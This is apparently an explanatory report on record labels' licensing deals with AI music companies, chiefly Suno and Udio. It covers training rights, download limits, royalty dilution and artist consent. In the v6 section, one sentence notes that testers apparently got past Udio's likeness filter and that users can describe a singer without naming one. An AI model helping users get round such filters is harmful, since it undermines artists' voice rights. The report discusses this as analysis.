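Kyncl defended the Suno deal on a podcast on 14 August 2026. He said that building a large audience is very difficult, and that when a company has done it and is willing to move to a licensed model, "you embrace it". He said the labels then get a new market that already has a fast-growing leader. He also said that users don't care about lawsuits, and that if they can't make songs on Suno they will go elsewhere, perhaps to an unlicensed open-source model "in a place that we can't touch", leaving artists and songwriters worse off. Kyncl, a former YouTube executive, compared Suno's position with YouTube's early copyright battles.

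He is right about the audience. Suno told the Boston court that more than 12 million people had made music with it. His prediction about where they would go is harder to assess, and he offered no evidence for it. Once a developer has published an open-source model, anyone can copy it, and no court can recall the copies. But running one takes some skill and equipment, so somebody who pays Suno $8 a month for convenience might just as easily move to another commercial service, possibly one the labels have licensed.

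Kyncl's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with what Warner asked for. Suno began capping downloads in September 2026, which gives subscribers who dislike the cap a reason to look for the same unlicensed alternatives. And if a start-up earns its licence by building an audience, the next one has an incentive to train on whatever it can find and sign later. Warner can answer that it still sues when it thinks it must. In August 2026 it joined Sony in a copyright suit against Anthropic. In a note to staff, Kyncl called licensing the "most effective lever" but insisted that litigation still mattered.

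Universal objects that Suno's users can take their songs elsewhere and compete with its artists. When Billboard asked whether this explained the lack of a deal, Nash was careful because of the lawsuit and replied that he would say yes if he treated the question as rhetorical. Money may also have been an obstacle. AI Law Wiki's *News UMG Sony Suno Settlement Impasse April 2026* (2026) cites a Digital Music News headline that attributed the impasse between Suno and Universal to fees and equity. The wiki is a weak source, but its explanation is compatible with Universal's objection, since Universal could reasonably demand a higher price for music that users can export.

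By holding out, Universal keeps a claim that could in theory be worth more than Suno. If it wins on fair use, it can demand terms that Warner could not get in 2025. But the lawsuits have not deterred investors, who valued Suno at about $500 million in 2024 and at more than ten times that two years later. Universal's artists also get no share of Suno's subscription revenue while the case continues, and a defeat would leave Universal in a weaker negotiating position than Warner had.

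Warner's choice looks safer for a label that doubts it would win on fair use. Universal's choice makes sense if it trusts the dilution argument, or if it expects exported songs to cost its artists more than Suno would pay. Outsiders can't make that comparison because neither Warner's price nor Universal's demand is public.

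## What may the AI companies do with the licensed music?

The companies have said more about what the licences allow than about what they cost. Permissions can differ greatly between "licensed" services. A licence to train a model on a record doesn't automatically allow a company to let its users remix that record or use the singer's voice. *From Litigation to Deals* (2026), an article from the American law firm Venable, distinguishes permission to train a model from permission to use its output, and from rules on what users may ask for.

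### Four permissions

Permission to train a model might cover a whole catalogue or a small selection of recordings and songs. It might also include stems, the separate vocal and instrumental tracks that make up a finished mix.

Once trained, the model can generate new songs in general styles, such as a country ballad that imitates nobody in particular. The labels have little legal control over this use. Nobody owns a genre, and section 114(b) permits sound-alike recordings. If an AI company has trained its model lawfully, a label can stop it from producing generic songs only by forbidding them in the training licence.

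A remixing service that turns a country record into reggae uses both the recording and the song, so it needs permission for both. A mash-up of two records can involve four copyrights. An AI cover needs permission for the song but may not need it for the original recording.

An AI company may need permission to imitate a named artist's voice, even if the song is entirely new. Such imitation involves voice and likeness rights, which the label may not control.

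The table shows which of these uses the companies have announced. A contract may still allow a use marked "Not mentioned", since outsiders haven't seen the contracts.

| Deal | Training | New songs in general styles | Remixes or covers of existing music | Named artists' voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, SoundLabs | Only on the artist's own voice data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, for the artist's private use |
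| Universal, Udio | Yes | Not mentioned for the new service | Yes | Yes, within limits the artist sets |
| Warner, Udio | Yes | Not mentioned for the new service | Yes, by opt-in | Yes, by opt-in |
| Universal, Sony, Warner, KLAY | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, reportedly | Not mentioned |
| Universal, Stability AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Warner, Stability AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
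| Warner, Suno | Yes, as Suno confirmed in 2026 | Yes | Planned, by opt-in | Planned, by opt-in |
| Universal, ElevenLabs (2026) | Not mentioned | Not part of the new service | Yes, by opt-in | "Personalized vocal experiences" |

### Udio's remixes and borrowed voices

When Universal settled, Sanchez told Udio's users in *A New Era of Music* that they would be able to make new music in an artist's voice and style, within limits set by the artist. They could also move a song into another genre, or combine artists, songs and styles in a mash-up. Universal said that Udio would train the technology behind the new service on "authorized and licensed music".

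More detail came from a private webinar that Udio held with the publisher Kobalt on 30 April 2026, at which Sanchez demonstrated the new app, called Starstruck. Hu (2026), in *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck*, describes a recording of the event obtained through a peer. The app has four modes, and each needs a different mix of rights:

- Cover keeps a song's words and music but gives it to another artist. Hu's hypothetical example is a Taylor Swift song in the style of Charli XCX. Udio would need the song from one set of owners and the voice from somebody else.
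- Reimagine keeps the lyrics and replaces the music, as if a different artist had written the song. Lyrics are part of the composition, so the songwriters and publishers would have to agree.
- Remix changes the genre or style of an existing recording, which requires the label's permission as well as the publishers'.
- Create sets a user's own lyrics to a chosen artist's voice, with limits on topic, language and style. Here the voice is probably the most important right.

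Users will always have to choose a specific artist and song. That makes Starstruck much narrower than the version of Udio that the labels sued, which would generate a jazz song about New York on request. Mash-ups, which Sanchez promised in October, are not one of the four modes, although Cover combines one artist's song with another's voice.

Sanchez told the webinar that whoever holds the participating artist's rights, not the user, will own the new recording, and that the user can't take it out of the app. According to Hu, Udio also intends most of the modes to create no new copyright in a composition.

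Udio's subscribers can use the old service until Starstruck arrives. When Udio ended downloads in October 2025, Sanchez gave paying users extra credits to make up for it. So on the day Udio settled with Universal, they could make more songs than before with the models Universal had sued over. The old service was still running in July 2026, when Udio added copy protection to the songs it streams, as Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026) reports.

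Universal has since licensed similar uses elsewhere. On 21 May 2026 it agreed to let Spotify's subscribers make AI covers and remixes of its songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*. Its multiyear September deal with ElevenLabs covers remixes, mash-ups and new interpretations of music by artists who opt in. The new service will operate separately from ElevenLabs' existing song generator, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026). Universal seems much more comfortable licensing products that start with a song people already know than programs that generate new songs in bulk.

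### KLAY and Stability AI

KLAY also begins with existing music, but it describes its product as a way of listening. Music Week's *Klay Vision signs AI licensing deals with all three major music companies* reports that KLAY's interactive tools will run on a "Large Music Model" trained entirely on licensed music. The companies haven't listed what listeners will be able to change, though Bloomberg reported plans to let people remake songs in different styles. They promised that everything made on the platform will "enhance, rather than replace, human creativity", but this is too vague to limit how the music is used. KLAY made a more specific promise in 2024 not to compete with artists' catalogues on existing services, but outsiders don't know whether the later licences include it.

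KLAY is also seeking licences from independent labels, publishers and songwriters. Without them, it cannot let listeners rework some of the majors' best-known records, such as "Johnny B. Goode", because the songs' publishers are outside the three major groups.

Stability AI's planned tools are for musicians who intend to release what they make, so they would need different terms. Venable points out that professional users often need stems, files they can download and edit, and a commercial warranty. A warranty here is a promise that the buyer can sell the result without infringing anyone's rights. Udio's closed app would be useless to a producer who has to deliver an album. But an artist who uses AI to rework their own recordings may need little beyond their own label's consent. Universal and Warner could therefore support a useful tool without opening their catalogues to Stability AI, but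 they have not said whether they plan to.

### What Suno's v6 can do

Suno has delivered more than the other start-ups. On 9 September 2026 it released three licensed models, as it had promised in its deal with Warner, and said it was retiring the old ones. The main one, v6, and the less predictable v6-wild are for paying subscribers, while anyone can use v6-mini.

Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data than it had used for earlier models. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026), the data combined licensed music with information about users' preferences and included nothing from Universal or Sony.

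Much of the licensed music at launch seems to have been Warner's. Suno also named BMG and Believe as partners, but Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* reports that their music was still "being added" at the time. Brody said Warner had "basically figured out which music" to supply, so Suno may have trained on only part of Warner's catalogue.

That selection would have been complicated, because the publishing arms of Universal and Sony own or co-own the songs on many Warner recordings. If Brody's statement about Universal and Sony applies to songs as well as recordings, Warner must have left those recordings out. If he meant only recordings, Suno would still need the publishers' permission, or a fair-use defence, for the songs. Neither Warner nor Suno has explained how it dealt with this.

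They also have not identified the catalogues, said how much music was in them, or described the training (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). When a reporter asked Brody how the new models work, he declined to give specifics, according to Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*.

The main use of v6 is making new songs in general styles, which Starstruck leaves out. Shulman (2026), in *Introducing v6*, invites users to begin with a "vibe, genre or mix of inspirations". Brody told Axios that Suno still blocks direct requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist or an existing song. It is unclear how well the block works, since the labels' testers apparently got past Udio's filter in 2024, and a user can always describe a singer without naming one.

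v6 also has remixing tools. A user can combine parts of several of their own songs, sample a guitar riff and build a beat around it, or have a gospel choir sing the chorus. But Suno says it screens uploaded audio and lyrics for unauthorised use, so these tools are not a licence to remix Warner's hits.

In what Brody calls "phase two", artists can opt in to having their songs remixed and their voices used, and get paid for it. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie is already trying something similar by letting fans change the lyrics and production of his music on Suno. Brody expects different ownership rules for such songs. Suno treats what v6 makes today as "an original creation" that belongs to the paying subscriber, whereas a reworked Gatie song would plainly be based partly on his work.

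### Did Suno make a clean start?

Training a model "from scratch" normally means starting with random parameters rather than an older model's. If Suno did this, v6 contains none of the parameters that its earlier models learned from tens of millions of unlicensed recordings. But Suno also built into v6 what Axios calls "technical and preference learnings" from those models.

The technical part is probably engineering knowledge, such as which model designs and training settings work best. It contains no music, and it's hard to see how a label could claim copyright in it, even though Suno's engineers learned some of it by experimenting with the label's recordings.

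Suno makes two versions of every song a user requests and collects signals about which one the user prefers. These preferences are of little use without some information about how the two versions sounded, and before September 2026 Suno's older models made both. Suno's engineers therefore probably used those songs in some form when they tuned v6. They may have needed only a few measurements from each song, or a separate program that had learned to score music the way listeners do.

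Suno told Music Business Worldwide that this user data was preference data, not audio that users had uploaded. That doesn't rule out audio that Suno had generated for them. Suno's terms of service let it use both uploads and generated songs to improve its models, but they don't show whether it has done so.

The distinction matters because one model can learn from another's output, a technique called distillation. If Suno had trained v6 directly on songs from its old models, much of what those models had learned from Universal's and Sony's recordings could have passed to v6 without anyone copying the recordings again. Scores based on users' preferences would pass on much less, perhaps mostly information about what listeners enjoy. The labels say in their second lawsuit that Suno did train on their music indirectly. Without the training records, outsiders can't tell how much those recordings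 still influence v6.

Even if the labels proved distillation, section 114(b) could weaken their case. If a generated song does not infringe the recording it imitates, copying that song to train v6 may not infringe the recording either. Publishers would have a better claim where the generated song repeated a protected melody.

To explain how v6 could be better than its predecessors without the two largest catalogues, Brody said many of the improvements come from research and from tuning the models to users' preferences, and "are actually not the data". He may be right, but the explanation is also convenient for a company facing billions of dollars in claims over its data. If he is right, the labels have a weaker negotiating position, since Suno would have less reason to pay for the music it left out.

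Brody's claim of a fresh start may well be accurate for the model's parameters and its licensed recordings, but it is less convincing for the business as a whole. Suno kept the users it attracted with the old models and what it had learned from their choices. It also promised to stop offering the old models, not to delete them, and it presumably has to preserve them as evidence while Universal and Sony are suing over them.

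### What has launched so far

By early December 2026, Suno appeared to be the only one of the three licensed start-ups with a new public product. Udio had not launched Starstruck, as far as news reports show, although Universal and Warner had both promised the service for 2026. ArtistDirect described it in September as still in development. KLAY doesn't seem to have opened its service to the public either, more than two years after it said a product was months away. As of September, the ElevenLabs service had no name or release date.

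This may be partly because Suno only had to replace the models in a service people already used. Its product also needs fewer people to agree. For new songs in general styles, Suno needs rights holders to supply training music. Starstruck needs artists and songwriters to join, and a single Cover may need the consent of both the song's writers and an unrelated singer. If this explanation is right, the permissions that give artists the most say also take the longest to turn into a product.

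Demand is uncertain too. Hu cites research by the firm MIDiA, which found that only 6% of consumers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia use AI music generators every month. These users are unusually keen on music, and 68% pay for a music subscription, compared with 36% of consumers generally. That is encouraging for Udio, but Hu doubts that fans will make enough remixes each month to justify a regular charge, because their interest tends to peak around a new album or tour.

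### The terms nobody outside has seen

The companies have not said how long the 2025 licences last, beyond general descriptions such as "multiyear", the word used for the ElevenLabs deal. A short licence would let a label raise its price or leave if AI songs began to displace its artists. A start-up would want a longer one because it has to build its product around the music.

It is also unknown which countries the licences cover. In its judgment against Suno, the Munich court treated storing a model on German servers as copying in its own right. A licence that covered only training in the United States might therefore leave an AI company open to infringement claims when it ran the finished model in Europe.

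Outsiders do not know what the labels may inspect under these deals. Sony was able to get a court order for a sample of Udio's logs because it was suing the company. A label that has settled has to rely on whatever audit rights it negotiated, and without them it could not check which recordings the start-up used or whether the filters work. Venable notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. This may help a little, though a model that only makes music may not count as general-purpose.

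The most important missing term may be what happens to a trained model when the licence ends. A streaming service that loses a label's licence can remove the label's tracks. An AI company can't remove recordings from a trained model as easily, because the influence of each one is spread across the model's parameters. Hu reports that a Kobalt member asked whether Udio could tell which training works had shaped a song, beyond the ones the user had picked. Sanchez replied that this was fundamentally difficult and perhaps impossible.

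When a licence expires, the contract could require the AI company to retire the model and train another without the label's music, which would be expensive. It could instead let the company keep using the model, with or without further payment. If Suno had to withdraw v6 when Warner's licence expired, Warner would have great power over the renewal price. But Warner would have given Suno something close to a permanent right in return for temporary income if Suno could keep v6 without further payment. Even if Suno had to retire v6, it might still benefit from having built it, since v6 itself draws on lessons from models that Suno has retired.

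## Can users download and publish the songs they make?

Suno's paying users can download a limited number of songs each month and release them on Spotify, but Udio's users can't download anything. Warner agreed to both arrangements within a week in November 2025. Universal argues that AI songs should stay on the service where people make them.

### How an exported song affects other people's royalties

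An exported song can earn royalties on a streaming service. Those royalties come from a shared pool that WIPO, the United Nations intellectual property agency, describes as finite.

Suppose a service has $1 million to pay out for a month in which its subscribers play 100 million tracks. Each play earns one cent, so a singer with a million plays gets $10,000. If AI tracks add five million plays, the pool doesn't grow, because subscribers pay the same monthly fee, and the service has to split it across 105 million plays. The singer still has a million plays but gets about $9,524. If the AI plays had instead replaced plays of other music, the total would have stayed at 100 million and the other music would have shared $950,000.

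Undetected plays by bots have the same effect. Services distribute the pool according to usage, so fake usage takes money from legitimate musicians (Venable, 2026). Bots existed before AI music, but a generator lets a fraudster spread fake plays over as many tracks as they like, which probably makes the plays harder to spot.

The financial case for a walled garden is that a fan who spends time on Udio doesn't reduce Spotify's royalty pool, as long as she keeps her Spotify subscription.

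### Udio's walled garden

Udio removed its download button as soon as it settled with Universal on 29 October 2025. Subscribers could no longer put their songs on streaming services or use them in their own content, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025). One subscriber called the change "absolutely unbelievable" on Reddit. VCPost's *Udio Users Scramble to Save Creations as Universal Settlement Forces Policy Shift* (2025) reports that Sanchez replied on Reddit, "we hate the fact we cannot offer downloads right now", and that paying subscribers were already leaving.

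Udio then reopened downloads for 48 hours, starting on Monday 3 November. Users kept full rights, including commercial rights, to any songs they downloaded in that window. Universal presumably agreed to this, even though it let users take a last batch of songs from the model Universal had sued over.

The subscribers had good reason to be angry. They had made their songs under terms that let them download and sell them, and Udio then changed the rules for songs that already existed. Anyone who missed the two-day download window can now play those songs only on Udio, for as long as Udio keeps them.

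Universal Music Group also announced that Udio would add "fingerprinting, filtering, and other measures" to the old service, but did not describe them. Fingerprinting normally means computing a short signature from a song's audio so that software can recognise the song elsewhere. Filtering usually means blocking requests or results that are too similar to protected music.

Even without a download button, users can capture the audio as it plays. Udio added copy protection in July 2026 that makes this harder. It works with the systems that Google, Apple and Microsoft build into their browsers and devices, according to Advanced Television.

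### Suno's download caps

Warner Music Group's deal with Suno allows downloads but limits them. In November 2025 Warner said that users with free accounts would be able to play and share their songs but not download them, and that paying users would get a monthly download allowance and could buy more. It did not say how large the allowance would be or how much extra downloads would cost.

Suno announced its download limits on 10 August 2026 in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service*, and they took effect on 3 September. Until then, paying subscribers could download as much as they liked. The table combines the new limits with prices from Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* and estimates of monthly output from the research firm Sacra.

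| Plan | Price per month | Songs a user can make per month | Downloads | Commercial use of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Nothing | No estimate | 7 in total | No |
| Pro | $8–$10 | About 500 | 20 a month | Yes |
| Premier | $24–$30 | About 2,000 | 60 a month | Yes |
| Premier, using Suno Studio | Included in Premier | Included in Premier | No limit | Yes |

A song and its stems count as one download, and unused downloads don't carry over to the next month, according to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*. The caps also apply to songs made before September. Suno told subscribers who had paid for a year of unlimited downloads that they could cancel.

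The seven free downloads are more generous than the terms Warner had announced, which allowed none, but they may not last. Accounts opened since 3 September get only occasional trial downloads, according to Suno's help centre in October, as cited in *Suno Download Limits* (2026) by Mubert, a rival AI music company.

Suno says the caps will make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". A Pro subscriber can now download only about 4% of the songs the plan lets them make. But Suno has more than two million paying subscribers, and at 20 downloads each they could still export 40 million songs a month. The streaming service Deezer receives about 2.7 million AI tracks a month from all generators combined. The caps can therefore reduce the number of AI tracks reaching streaming services only if a small number of accounts produce most of them.

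That is plausible, since few people who make songs for fun upload hundreds of them. But someone who does can buy extra downloads, open more accounts, or pay for Premier and export through Suno Studio, the company's production software, which has no download limit. Suno exempted Studio to avoid disrupting professional work, and it is hard to see how the company would tell a busy producer from a spammer. The price isn't much of an obstacle either, because a Pro download costs about 40 cents, which a fraudster would recover after forty plays at the one cent a play in the example above. The caps would mainly hurt someone who relies on thousands of songs with a handful of plays each.

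Marking the files might do more. Suno's new terms let the company attach a fingerprint, watermark or metadata showing which plan a song came from and whether the user had permission to download it. If streaming services and distributors check for these marks, they can reject songs that came from free accounts or were recorded during playback. The European Union's AI Act required Suno to put machine-readable marks on its output by 2 December 2026 in any case. The terms also forbid users to rip songs from Suno's streams. Three weeks after publishing the terms, Suno formally admitted that it had used a ripping program on YouTube.

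### Walled gardens or open studios?

Universal's Michael Nash and Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, publicly argued about this at the start of 2026, well before the caps. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’* (2026) describes both positions.

Nash said on a Billboard podcast in late January that a walled garden should let fans interact deeply with artists and their music, but not make derivatives "that you then take off of the platform" and post on Spotify or social media. Otherwise, he said, the service uses an artist's music and brand to create competition for that artist. He had earlier told *Rolling Stone* that Suno's approach risked "direct cannibalisation".

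Sinclair, who spent nearly two decades at Warner before joining Suno, replied on 2 February in a LinkedIn post titled "Open studios, not walled gardens". He argued that if the industry had locked music into closed systems over the past 25 years, there would be no streaming as people know it, no legal music on video-sharing platforms, and no bedroom producers on the Hot 100.

His first example, Spotify, is a poor one because the service is fairly closed. Subscribers can play almost anything but can't take the files to another service, which is partly why the labels accepted streaming. The bedroom producers are a better example. They succeeded because they could release what they made, and nobody expected the companies that sold them software to keep the results. A musician who uses Suno to write a demo or add strings to a track needs the file for the same reason.

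Nash's argument also fits some products much better than others. If Udio's Starstruck lets a fan put one star's voice on another's song, the result depends on both artists' names, and an exported copy could compete directly with their own releases. Suno's v6 mostly makes new songs in general styles. These may compete with Universal's artists, but no more obviously than a new band does, and they don't use anybody's brand. Universal's objection to them is really about how Suno trained its models and how much music those models can produce.

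Suno already treats remixes more strictly than other songs. When one user reworks another's song with Suno's Remix feature, they can use the result only for personal, non-commercial purposes, whatever their plan and even after a permitted download. Suno could extend that rule to the remixes of Warner's artists that it plans for "phase two". The two companies would then differ less than their executives' statements suggest.

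### How much AI music do people upload, and how much do they hear?

Deezer publishes the most regular figures on AI uploads. It counted about 20,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in April 2025, or 18% of all uploads. By January 2026 there were 60,000 a day, or 39%, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. In October, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) put the number at nearly 90,000, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

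Udio's closure in October 2025 did not visibly reduce AI-generated uploads to Deezer. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports 30,000 a day that September and 50,000 in November. This is not surprising, because Suno was much larger and still open. It is not yet clear whether Suno's caps have helped, because Deezer published its October figure less than six weeks after they began.

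These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If 85% is typical, real people playing AI tracks made up roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of Deezer's streams. Deezer doesn't pay for plays it identifies as fraudulent.

Universal gave investors almost the same figure on 5 March 2026, when Nash said that genuine listening to AI music was "less than half of 1%", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more* (2026). He attributed this to "the best available data" and cited Deezer's 85% in the same answer, so his figure may come largely from Deezer and shouldn't count as separate confirmation. He added that Apple had excluded two billion fraudulent streams in a year and that Spotify had removed tens of millions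 of spam tracks.

Nash also showed that the ten most prominent AI acts of 2025 ranked between 7,049th and 92,141st in the world. But a top ten could miss most AI listening, which may be spread thinly across many little-known acts because tens of thousands of new tracks arrive every day.

The singer in the invented example would lose little at this scale. If AI tracks had 2% of all plays and the service refused to pay for the 85% of those plays that were fraudulent, she would lose about $30 of her $10,000. If the service paid for all of them, she would lose about $200. So fraud has mattered more than competition so far, and a streaming service can fight fraud without anyone closing Suno.

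The low figures may not last. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, which must reduce how often people hear them, and a service that promoted them might get a different result. Listeners can't be relied on to reject AI songs by ear either. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Deezer commissioned in November 2025, 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. Deezer's count also excludes music that is only partly AI-generated, such as a singer's track with an AI backing.

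Universal's research found that 69% of people who stream music were uninterested in AI artists and only 11% were interested. Nash told the same investors that about half of consumers under 45 were interested in using AI for activities such as remixing and personalising songs. Complete Music Update's *Lucian is the hostess with the mostess* (2026) reports that this second finding came from 8,988 of the 28,000 people surveyed, all of whom the researchers had already classed as open to AI in music. It is therefore weak evidence of how many customers a walled garden would attract.

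Nash's reassurance to investors was awkward for Universal's lawsuit against Suno. Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group that has Suno among its partners, said Universal had admitted that dilution "has no basis in fact". Wieduwilt (2026) replies in *UMG told investors AI music is "not a material issue"* that courts look at potential harm, not current impact. That may be a sufficient answer, but Universal still has to persuade a judge that a problem it calls immaterial today will become serious.

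Nash said Universal's contracts with streaming services also protect it by removing purely AI-generated tracks from the calculation of its share. Outsiders haven't seen these clauses, but the example shows how one might work. Suppose Universal has 30 million of the original 100 million plays, and AI tracks add five million that the service pays for. Universal still gets 30% of the pool, or $300,000, instead of about $286,000. If the service doesn't cover the difference, the remaining $700,000 is divided among the other 75 million plays. A singer on an independent label without such a clause would then get about $9,333 for her million plays, instead of the $9,524 she would have received without Universal's clause.

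## Do artists have to agree before their music is used?

The labels say they will ask artists before an AI service imitates their voices or lets users rework their songs. They mostly don't ask before licensing music for training. Announcements rarely separate these uses from training, so an artist who reads that a deal is "opt-in" could easily think that training also requires her consent.

### What the companies promised

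Before the Udio settlement, Sir Lucian Grainge told Universal's staff that the company would seek explicit consent whenever AI imitated an artist's voice or reworked or mashed up existing songs, according to Complete Music Update's *Artists must have creative control in AI deals* (2025). He took a similar position on 21 May 2026, hours after Universal agreed to let fans make AI covers and remixes on Spotify, saying "Name and likeness, voice are all opt in" (Wieduwilt, 2026, *Lucian Grainge draws UMG's AI line*). Neither statement, as reported, gives artists a say over AI training.

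Kyncl made a narrower promise in a November 2025 blog post. He wrote that one of Warner's "non-negotiable principles" was that a new AI song could use an artist's or songwriter's name, image, likeness or voice only if that person had opted in (Music Business Worldwide's *Suno will be reading Robert Kyncl's new blog post very closely*). Warner added compositions days later when it announced the Suno deal, promising "full control over whether and how" they appear in new AI music (quoted in Simpson's *Artists and songwriters will have full control*). Neither list includes recordings, which are what a record label mainly owns.

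Suno seems to interpret the promise of control over "compositions" in AI music as excluding training. It trained v6 on music that Warner chose and left the opt-in for artists to a later phase, Music Business Worldwide reports. Warner may have consulted some artists privately, but neither company has said so. A songwriter might think the promise includes training, since a model trained on her songs draws on them in some sense whenever it generates a new one.

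Udio makes the broadest promise about outputs. Its CEO, Andrew Sanchez, said in May 2026 that users of its new app would be able to make music in the style of a favourite artist or song "provided they've opted in" (Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on 'walled gardens' in AI music* (2026)). American copyright law doesn't protect style, so Udio may not be legally required to give artists this choice. But it has a commercial reason to seek their cooperation. Sanchez says more than 90% of Udio's users ask for a song in the style of a favourite artist or song, and under this policy the app can only meet those requests if the artists opt in.

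The table shows where each company promised to get the artist's or songwriter's agreement first.

| Promise | Voice imitation | Remixes and mash-ups | Compositions | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, memo to staff, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, when AI reworks a song | Not mentioned |
| Warner, Kyncl's blog post, November 2025 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Warner and Suno, November 2025 | Yes | Not mentioned separately | Yes | Not mentioned |
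| Udio, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Suno, September 2026 | Yes, planned | Yes, planned | Not mentioned | No, the rights holder chooses the music |

People who follow the subject closely have interpreted "opt-in" differently. Music Business Worldwide's *The settlement between Universal and Udio is a win for musicians everywhere*, an opinion piece that welcomed Universal's deal, called the artists' opt-in "crucial" and contrasted it with Udio's old defence of training on "publicly available" music, which suggests that the writer thought the opt-in covered training. Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that Universal lets artists opt in or out of AI training, which conflicts with most other accounts. Universal may let some artists object, but music that is used unless the artist objects is still included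 by default.

### Who decides about training?

In October 2025 a senior label executive told the *Financial Times* that whether a label seeks an artist's consent depends on the artist's record contract. The executive added that "it would be impossible to go back to artists each time", and that most artists trust their label to do the right deals for them. Complete Music Update, which quoted these remarks, called the last claim "bordering on delusional".

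One anonymous executive can't speak for all three majors, but later reports suggest that they took the same view. Complete Music Update reported that the majors are not seeking general consent before they license music for training (*As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together*, 2026). Three weeks later, it wrote more tentatively that the plan "seems to be to opt everyone in by default" (*Warner Music insists 'new use' clause in union agreement doesn't mean musicians*, 2026).

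In June 2026, 31 organisations of artists, songwriters and managers wrote in an open letter that major labels and publishers were sending letters to people under contract, "informing them that they will be opted in to AI-related uses by default" (European Music Managers Alliance's *Artists Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals Without Meaningful Consent* (2026)). The organisations did not name the senders or quote their letters, so outsiders can't check whether "AI-related uses" means training, or how an artist could object. The organisations are a party to the dispute, but they also represent the managers who would handle such letters. The IFPI, the record companies' international trade body, replied by pointing to the labels' lawsuits against AI companies. In the statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff's Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse*,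 it did not deny that labels had sent the letters.

The most direct public statement from a major label came from Universal's Michael Nash at the time of the Udio settlement. He said Universal was still working out how much of its catalogue to provide for training, and that its approach was "really around where we have rights and the ability to convey our content". A Universal source said the company did not intend to provide everything and that "a very rigorous process of clearance" was under way (Rolling Stone's *Why the Biggest Record Company Is Teaming Up With the AI-Music Company*). Clearance normally means checking that a company holds the rights it is about to license. Where a contract requires the artist's approval, Universal would have to get it. For other artists, the process Nash described depends on whether Universal has the right to license the music, rather than on whether the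 artist is willing.

### Why a label may not need to ask

The owner of a recording can give permission to copy it for AI training. An artist who has signed her master recordings over to a label doesn't own the copyright in them, so she can refuse only if her contract limits the label's power over them.

Many American contracts contain few such limits. Music AI Partners' *AI Clauses Are the New 360 Deals* (2026), a blog post from a consultancy that sells advice to labels, gives a typical example, the right to exploit a master "in all media now known or hereafter devised". Lawyers use this wording so that a label doesn't have to predict the next technology. Contracts may also let the label include an artist's music in a blanket licence, which covers all or much of a catalogue. Labels originally used such provisions for deals with services like TikTok and Instagram.

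*Billboard* investigated these contracts in April 2026. Music lawyer Jason Boyarski told the magazine that some labels had already taken the position that they "technically don't need special approvals to train", according to AXS TV's *31 Music Groups Warn Labels and Publishers to Stop Misusing Artist Rights*. This is the labels' own reading of contracts that mostly predate AI music generators. An artist could answer that she agreed to people hearing her songs when she let her label license them to TikTok, and that using them to help build a machine that makes competing songs is different. Much would depend on the exact wording of her contract. An artist who owns her masters and only licenses them to a label for a limited time is in a much stronger position.

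A label's rights in a singer's recordings may not extend to her voice. Complete Music Update's *Warner Music boss outlines AI strategy of "legislate, litigate and license"* (2025) explains that record and publishing contracts usually concentrate on copyright and don't generally grant wide rights over a person's image, personal data or trademarks. An AI company that cloned a singer's voice with only her label's permission could therefore infringe her rights, and the label might be liable too. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* adds that a performer doesn't hand over such rights merely by taking part in a recording session. The labels' promises to ask artists before licensing their voices are therefore probably less generous than they sound, because the labels would be taking a legal risk if they didn't ask.

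An AI company can train its model first and collect permissions for voices later, blocking requests for any singer who hasn't agreed. But if every artist had to agree before training, the company would have to wait for their answers or train without the music of those who hadn't replied.

Songwriters' rights in a song may be divided among several publishers, so one co-writer's publisher may agree to license it while another's refuses. In at least some countries, collecting societies such as GEMA will also have to be involved in licensing the songs.

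### AI clauses in new contracts

*Billboard* found explicit AI clauses in some recent contracts from three companies, mostly in Germany and France. B1 Recordings, a dance label owned by Sony, claimed "unlimited, exclusive rights" to use a recording in generative AI systems, including for training. Believe's October 2025 distribution agreement allowed the company to license music to "research, train, develop and test gen AI models". A German distribution contract from BMG contained an "AI Right" over songs created during its term (Wieduwilt, 2026, *Labels are quietly adding AI training rights to record contracts*).

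B1's clause gives the label exclusive AI rights to a recording, so the artist can't license it to a different AI company on better terms. According to Music AI Partners, BMG's contract also reportedly prevents the artist from delivering tracks made with AI but allows BMG to use AI to adapt the artist's music.

The consultancy adds that German and French law makes labels spell out the rights they want, which would explain why the clauses turned up there. A German artist can therefore see the clause and try to have it removed. Colin Morrissey, an artists' lawyer, told *Billboard* that explicit grants for AI training are still rare in major-label contracts in the United States. The labels may think the older, broader wording already gives them the right, so the lack of an explicit grant doesn't mean American artists have kept it.

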